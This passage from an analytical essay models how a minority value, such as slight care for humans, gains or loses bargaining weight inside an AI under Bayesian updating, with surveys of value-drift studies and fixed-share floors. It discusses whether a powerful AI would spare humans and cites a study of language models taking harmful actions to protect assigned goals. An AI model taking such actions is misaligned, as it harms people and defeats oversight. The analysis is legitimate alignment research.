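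Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models. Each trader is a pair of prompts for the same unchanging model, one for when it may bid and one for what it does. The winner of each auction pays its bid to the previous winner and collects any reward, and all traders pay rent. The system removes traders with negative wealth and makes altered copies of rich ones. Each trader enters with a fixed bid slightly above its rivals' bids at the first step where it can act, so every newcomer gets at least one trial. Wealth determines which traders survive and multiply, but not which trader wins an auction.

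On a set of math problems, traders limited to short outputs raised their joint accuracy from 15.9 percent to 57.0 percent in the best run, compared with 51.9 percent for the same model working alone without that limit. But the traders averaged only 43.9 percent over several runs, so they did not reliably beat the single model. On questions about company finances, they averaged 52.5 percent, against 45.0 percent for a single model with all the tools. Rewriting failed traders mattered more than the auction, since removing the rewriting step lowered the average to 26.0 percent, while removing the auction lowered it only to 48.0 percent.

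In a chip-design task, wealth concentrated in families of traders that repeatedly helped set new records. To test whether a generalist would take over the finance economy, Qi and colleagues added a trader with access to every tool. It multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single trader, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight each. These economies are small, with 10 to 17 traders, according to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*. Payments stop after training, so wealth no longer moves while the system is in use.

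### Values in language models during training

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure competing values in language models, some during training, but none measures a shift driven by beliefs. Testing for such a shift would require a model with two outlooks, each combining a factual belief with an unrelated value. Researchers would then train the model on evidence about the fact alone and check whether the value paired with the supported belief gained influence, as Alice's values do when the cake is red.

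*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) came closest to following values over time. The researchers asked versions of the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training. Another language model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Training on mostly neutral conversations raised one Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, while training on a dataset with mostly supportive answers made the same model more supportive.

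This stage rewards a model for predicting the example answers, so a stance that predicts them well gains influence. This resembles Critch's rule. But because the examples express the stance directly, the experiment cannot distinguish learning a value from gaining confidence in a belief that happens to go with it.

The next stage usually trains a model to prefer some answers to others. This training changed the models' stances very little with standard data, in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly take similar stances. Bhatia and colleagues then made 9,453 pairs of answers with opposite stances. With these, a common method called direct preference optimization strongly amplified a stance the model already expressed often, but moved the model only partway toward a stance it rarely expressed. The method compares the model with an earlier version of itself, which keeps it near its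 starting point. A value with a small share may therefore gain slowly under this method, for reasons unrelated to predictive accuracy, even when the training data favor it.

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated weights much like those in Harsanyi's sum. Language models chose what someone should say about, for example, a friend's disappointing cake. The researchers explained the choices using three utilities: giving accurate information, making the friend feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. They fitted the weights at intervals during preference training, for eight combinations of model, data and method. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the data or the method. But all three utilities use the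 same account of how a listener interprets words, so none of them can gain weight by predicting better than the others.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, used the internal activity of five finished models to predict which of two conflicting values, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, would prevail. The predictions scored between 0.69 and 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one model, changing that activity also shifted the trade-off in the intended direction for all eight pairs of values tested. Applying a method like this repeatedly during training might reveal changes in bargaining weight that don't show in a model's answers.

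Any such measurement would have to keep the form of the questions fixed. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that language models have structured priorities, but these depend on how researchers elicit them. In one of those studies, the priorities shifted without further training when the questions changed from multiple choice to open-ended.

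## When a minority value's share grows and when it collapses

No experiment has measured the bargaining weight of a slight concern for humans inside an AI. But the theorem's rule implies how such a weight would change, given its starting value and the beliefs that come with it. Suppose a minority value starts with a weight of 5 percent and a single rival, the majority, has the other 95 percent.

### The average change per observation

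The minority's odds against the majority start at 1 to 19, and each observation multiplies them by the ratio of the two likelihoods. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If P_min(o) and P_maj(o) are the probabilities that the two parties gave to an observation o just before it occurred, then

change in log-odds = ln P_min(o) − ln P_maj(o).

To find the average change, multiply this difference by the true probability p(o) of each possible observation and add up the results. Adding and subtracting ln p(o) leaves the total the same and lets one regroup the terms:

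average change = Σ p(o) ln [p(o) / P_maj(o)] − Σ p(o) ln [p(o) / P_min(o)] = D_maj − D_min.

Each D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of one party's beliefs from the truth. The minority therefore gains on average whenever its beliefs are closer to the truth than the majority's, even if both are wrong.

Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, and a change of 0.01 nats alters the odds by about 1 percent. The log-odds start at −2.94 and reach 0 when the two weights are equal. With an average advantage of 0.01 nats per observation, the minority reaches equal weight after about 294 observations. With an average disadvantage of the same size, its weight falls to 0.01 percent (log-odds of −9.21) after about 627 observations.

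An advantage of 0.01 nats is small, about what a party that knows a coin is fair has over one that thinks it lands heads 57 percent of the time.

Luck matters a good deal over a few hundred observations. Blume and Easley split the change in the log of such a ratio into a steady drift, which is the average above, and a random part that averages to zero. With the coin, the random part has a standard deviation of about 0.14 nats per toss, which grows to 2.4 nats after 294 tosses. A minority that knows the coin is fair would then typically have a weight between 8 and 92 percent.

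A minority that is wrong is less likely to recover by luck. To reach equal weight, the ratio of the minority's likelihood to the majority's must rise from 1 to 19. If the majority's beliefs are exactly right, the average of this ratio stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 19 is at most 1 in 19, however long the agent runs. By the same reasoning, if the minority is exactly right, its chance of ever falling to a weight of 0.01 percent is at most about 1 in 526.

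### From weight to share of outcomes

The minority's share depends on the utility functions as well as its weight. Suppose the minority has Alice's beliefs about cakes, so it gives red a 90 percent chance, and the majority has Bob's. With the same payoffs as before, a party needs a weight above 1/3 to get half the cake and above 2/3 to get all of it.

If the first cake is red, the minority's odds rise from 1:19 to 9:19 and its weight from 5 to 32 percent, but it still gets nothing. If the second cake is also red, the odds become 81:19 and the weight 81 percent, so the minority goes straight from getting nothing to getting the whole cake.

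A small change in the starting weight can change the result. A minority that started with 5.3 percent instead of 5 would get half of the first red cake, because its weight would rise to just over 1/3. The order of events also matters. If the first cake is green, the minority's weight falls to 0.6 percent, and it then needs three red cakes in a row to reach 81 percent.

Diminishing returns soften these jumps. Economists often use utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, in which an extra unit is worth c^(−g) to a party that already has c units. The number g determines how quickly further units lose value. At g = 1 utility is logarithmic. An agent that maximizes the weighted sum divides a resource so that moving a little of it from one party to the other would gain nothing:

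w₁ × c₁^(−g) = w₂ × c₂^(−g), so c₁ / c₂ = (w₁ / w₂)^(1/g).

The ratio of the shares therefore equals the ratio of the weights raised to the power 1/g. If the weights are 1 to 10,000 and g is 2, the shares are 1 to 100. The table gives the minority's share for several weights.

| Minority's weight | Share if g = 0.5 | Share if g = 1 | Share if g = 2 | Share if g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.000001% | 0.01% | 1% | 9% |
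| 5% | 0.3% | 5% | 19% | 32% |
| 32% | 18% | 32% | 41% | 45% |
| 81% | 95% | 81% | 67% | 59% |

A high g helps whichever party has less weight, but it only delays a collapse. If the minority's disadvantage is 0.01 nats per observation, its share falls to 0.01 percent after 627 observations when g is 1 and after about 1,548 when g is 2.

The formula assumes that both parties want the same resource and have the same g. The result changes if the majority has no diminishing returns. Suppose the minority's utility is the logarithm of its land in acres, while the majority's utility is its number of acres. The best division then gives the minority 1/19 of an acre whether the total is one acre or a million, so any land the agent adds later goes to the majority.

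### Four kinds of disagreement

If the two parties make the same predictions, the minority's weight stays at 5 percent, but with the cake payoffs the minority never gets any cake.

**Beliefs that converge.** Suppose the majority knows the truth from the start, while the minority considers several models of the world and gives the true one a prior probability of 10 percent. The minority's probability for any series of observations is a weighted average over its models, so it is at least a tenth of the probability under the true model. The minority's odds can therefore fall by at most a factor of 10, from 1:19 to 1:190, which leaves it a weight of about 0.5 percent. Its weight stops falling once it has learned the truth, but the weight it lost is not restored.

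This bound holds only if the minority gave the truth a nonzero prior probability. If the minority has to estimate a quantity that could take any value in a range, its loss keeps growing, though more and more slowly. As with the learning traders that Blume and Easley studied, a minority with one more unknown to estimate than the majority loses share, falling from 5 percent to roughly 0.05 percent over 10,000 observations. If both have the same unknowns to estimate, the gap normally stays bounded.

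When the minority's predictions stay worse than the majority's by a fixed average amount, its odds decline exponentially. An average disadvantage of 0.01 nats per observation halves them about every 69 observations. The rule also weights old and new evidence equally. If the minority predicts worse for 1,000 observations and then better by the same margin, it needs another 1,000 to regain its original odds.

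**If the minority gave zero probability to an event that then happens**, its weight falls to zero and stays there, as happened to the principal who thought that ice was never slippery. A party that gave the event even a small probability can recover. Suppose the majority gave an event a 50 percent chance and the minority gave it 1 percent. When the event happens, the minority's weight falls from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, and an advantage of 0.01 nats per observation would restore it in about 391 observations. If the minority had given the event one chance in a million, recovery would take about 1,312 observations. Critch and Russell also note that if every party gave zero probability to what happened, all the terms in the agent's rule are zero, so the rule permits any action.

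The next table compares a minority in each of these four situations after 1,000 observations, apart from the effects of luck.

| Minority's beliefs | Weight after 1,000 observations |
|---|---|
| Same as the majority's | 5% |
| Learns the truth, which it gave a 10% prior | at least 0.5% |
| Always worse by 0.01 nats | 0.0002% |
| Called one of the observations impossible | 0% |

### Why the merit of a value plays no part

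The drift formula contains each party's probabilities but no utilities. If two parties exchanged their utility functions and kept their beliefs and starting weights, the same observations would produce the same sequence of weights. For example, if one party wanted to end all disease and the other wanted to cover the planet in golf courses, the exchange would give each goal the weights the other would have had.

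A value's prospects therefore depend on the beliefs that accompany it, and the value can influence those beliefs. People who want something to be true often overestimate its probability, and a party that did this would lose weight even if it were wrong only occasionally. Suppose it made the same predictions as an accurate majority in nine observations out of ten, but in the tenth it put the chance of a welcome event at 71 percent when the true probability was 50 percent. Each such error would lower the log of its weight relative to the majority's by 0.1 nats on average, or 0.01 nats per observation overall. At that rate, its share would fall from 5 percent to 0.01 percent in about 627 observations.

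### A slight care for humans

A subagent that cares slightly about humans might also predict them well, because trying to give people what they want requires representing their wants, and this may help it foresee what they will do. Suppose people accept a certain kind of offer 80 percent of the time, and the caring subagent predicts 80 percent while the majority predicts 60. The caring subagent then gains an average of 0.09 nats on the majority per offer, so its weight rises from 5 percent to 50 percent after about 32 offers. Other observations in between don't change this count if both sides assign them the same probabilities.

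The weakness of this argument is that predicting people doesn't require caring about them. Any party that has to deal with people has reason to learn how they behave, whatever its aims. A fraudster, for example, studies what victims want. Once the majority predicts people equally well, the caring party stops gaining weight, although it keeps what it has already gained.

The caring party might instead have sentimental beliefs. Suppose it expects people to keep 90 percent of their promises, but they keep 80 percent, as the majority predicts. This error lowers the caring party's log odds against the majority by an average of about 0.04 nats per promise, so its share falls from 5 percent to 0.01 percent after about 141 promises. Its beliefs could also be out of date. If the care formed when people still checked most of an AI's work, the caring party might keep expecting them to check long after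 they had stopped.

Caring does not require either kind of error. The caring party could keep its values and adopt the majority's forecasts, and if it did so before the first observation, its weight would stay at 5 percent. But in a trained network, there may be no one who can make that choice for it.

The third possibility is that the weights don't change, because all the agent's values share one model of the world, as in the original account of shard theory. If the values shared only part of that model, their weights would still change, but more slowly. If the caring party had an advantage or disadvantage of 0.01 nats on one observation in a thousand and agreed with the majority about the rest, the changes would take a thousand times as long. Reaching equal weight would take about 294,000 observations, which may not be many for an AI that runs for years.

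#### How small a weight is enough

Some researchers hope that even a very slight care for humans would lead a powerful AI to spare them, because sparing them would cost it so little. In terms of the weighted sum, the agent protects people when

w_min × (benefit to the caring party) > w_maj × (cost to the majority).

At a weight of 5 percent, the caring party's gain has to be more than 19 times the majority's loss. If the majority loses only a billionth as much from protecting people as the caring party gains, a weight of slightly more than one in a billion is enough. Skeptics reply that a person who is slightly fond of a flower will pave over it if they want a parking space there a little more. The formula allows for both outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what the majority could do with the land, energy or attention that humans need.

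An exponential decline would quickly use up even a very large margin. With a disadvantage of 0.01 nats per observation, the caring party's odds fall from 1 in 19 to one in a billion after about 1,778 observations. The hope therefore requires not only that kindness take few resources, but also that the caring party have no lasting disadvantage in prediction or that something other than evidence set the weights.

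A related argument is that competition would hardly weaken an AI's slight care for humans. If one AI spends a millionth of its resources on people in every round of growth and an otherwise identical rival spends nothing, it takes about 693,000 rounds for the kinder AI's resources to fall to half of the rival's. An AI that planned far ahead could even put off helping people until the competition was over. This argument concerns the resources used in acting on a value. A subagent that predicts poorly loses bargaining weight at the same rate whether or not it spends anything, and having a tiny weight doesn't protect it.

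#### Which kind of care gains weight

Even growth could turn out badly for people if the party gaining weight cares about them in the wrong way. One party might aim to satisfy the choices people actually make, and another the choices they would make after careful thought. The first may well predict behavior better, since people often act without careful thought. If it does, evidence would move weight from the second party to the first, even if people would rather have the second in charge. A party that wanted to see wrongdoers suffer could also gain weight by predicting people well.

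A change in the agent's concepts can also make a value ineffective without reducing its weight. People who stopped believing in harvest gods stopped trying to please them because they thought the gods did not exist, not because they had decided the gods mattered less than other things. Some skeptics expect concepts such as "what humans want" to break down in a similar way as an AI comes to understand minds better. The caring party might then keep its 5 percent of the bargaining weight but no longer prefer one action to another.

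#### If nobody knows who predicts better

Suppose an observer is sure that either the caring party or the majority has exactly the right beliefs, and thinks each is equally likely to be right. In the long run, the party that is right gets almost all the weight. The observer should therefore expect the caring party's weight to rise from 5 percent to an average of 50 percent. More generally, lasting disagreement raises a minority's expected weight if its chance of being right is greater than its starting weight.

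That average combines a 50 percent chance of nearly everything with a 50 percent chance of nearly nothing. The gamble is attractive if the goal is to get as much as possible, but a guaranteed weight of 5 percent may be much better for people who need only to be left with the Earth and some sunlight.

### A floor under every weight

One way to limit the losses comes from research on forecasting. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, study how to combine many forecasters when the best one changes from time to time. Their fixed-share update first adjusts the weights in the light of each forecaster's accuracy, which for probability forecasts means applying Bayes' rule. It then takes a small fraction α of every weight, pools these contributions and redistributes them. In the version that divides the pool evenly among all n parties,

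new weight = (1 − α) × (weight after Bayes' rule) + α/n.

No weight can then end a round below α/n. With two parties and α = 0.01, each weight ends the round between 0.5 and 99.5 percent. Even a party that assigned zero probability to the observation ends the round with 0.5 percent. As noted in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013), setting α to 0 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and setting it to 1 gives weights that never change.

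The floor makes recovery much faster. Suppose the minority's weight starts at 5 percent, and ten green cakes appear, followed by a run of red ones. Under Bayes' rule, the weight reaches 81 percent after 12 red cakes. With α = 0.01, it never falls below 0.5 percent and reaches 82 percent after the third red cake.

*Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) tested this with 20,000 simulated forecasters over 1,400 rounds. The best forecaster changed every 200 rounds but was always one of the same three. An update without sharing, which works like Bayes' rule, settled on the first good forecaster and never switched. Fixed share made extra errors after each change but then recovered.

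Fixed share did worse overall than the update without sharing when one forecaster was best for stretches of 200 rounds and another for stretches of only 50. The second forecaster's weight could not rise far enough before its stretch ended. Bousquet and Warmuth improved on both methods by dividing the pooled weight according to past distributions of weights instead of evenly. A forecaster that had once done well then kept a higher weight than the others, and after about five short stretches the second forecaster could take over before its stretch ended. A value whose beliefs are only occasionally useful might need this kind of memory, because an equal minimum weight for every value would leave it too little time to recover.

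When conditions change, sharing can also make the combined forecast more accurate. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) applies the method to forecasts of hard-drive failures. A Bayesian mixture finished about 3 nats behind the best single forecaster, while fixed share beat that forecaster by 394 to 420 nats in a quarterly test and by 518 to 527 in a yearly one. If one forecaster stays best throughout, sharing makes the combined forecast less accurate. Bousquet and Warmuth's bound implies that, in this case, α = 0.01 raises the upper limit on loss by at most about 0.01 nats per observation compared with Bayesian updating.

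#### The cost in Pareto optimality

An agent that used fixed share for its bargaining weights would no longer be Pareto optimal. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and α is 0.01. After ten red cakes and then three green ones, Bayes' rule still favors Alice by 9⁷ to 1, so the robot would give her the last cake. Under fixed share, the three green cakes reduce her weight to 18 percent, so Bob gets it. After ten green cakes and then three red ones, fixed share gives Alice the last cake for the same reason.

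Alice and Bob would both gain by swapping these two cakes. By Alice's beliefs, the history with ten red cakes is about 4.8 million times as likely as the one with ten green cakes, so she would much rather have the cake that follows it. Bob's beliefs are the reverse. So by their own beliefs, both do worse under the fixed-share policy than under the same policy with the swap.

Fixed share would be right for an agent that thought the hidden coin in Critch's proof might be tossed again at any step. But neither Alice nor Bob believes the other's probabilities might suddenly become correct. If they did, they would have allowed for it in their own forecasts.

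Dividing the pool evenly also moves the weights when no evidence favors either side. If a minority with 5 percent shares all the majority's beliefs, α = 0.01 raises its weight to about 34 percent after 100 observations, and the two weights eventually become equal. A majority would be unlikely to agree to this. Returning the pool in proportion to the starting weights keeps the minority at 5 percent as long as both predict equally well, but it lowers the minority's floor to 0.05 percent.

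A floor on a party's bargaining weight does not guarantee it a share of the outcome. At a weight of 0.5 percent, a party with the cake payoffs gets nothing, while one that divides a resource with g = 2 gets about 7 percent. If a party cares about humans, a floor of 0.5 percent means that the agent protects them whenever the benefit to that party is more than 199 times the loss to the majority, however badly the party has predicted. Without a floor, the required ratio could grow without limit.

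The floor protects every party equally, including any that want to harm people, and it gets lower as the number of parties grows. With 1,000 parties and α = 0.01, each is guaranteed only 0.001 percent of the weight. A caring party that trusts its own forecasts may also see little need for a floor, because it expects to gain weight under the theorem's rule, as Alice and Bob each did. The people it cares about have more reason to want one, because they can't be sure its forecasts are good.
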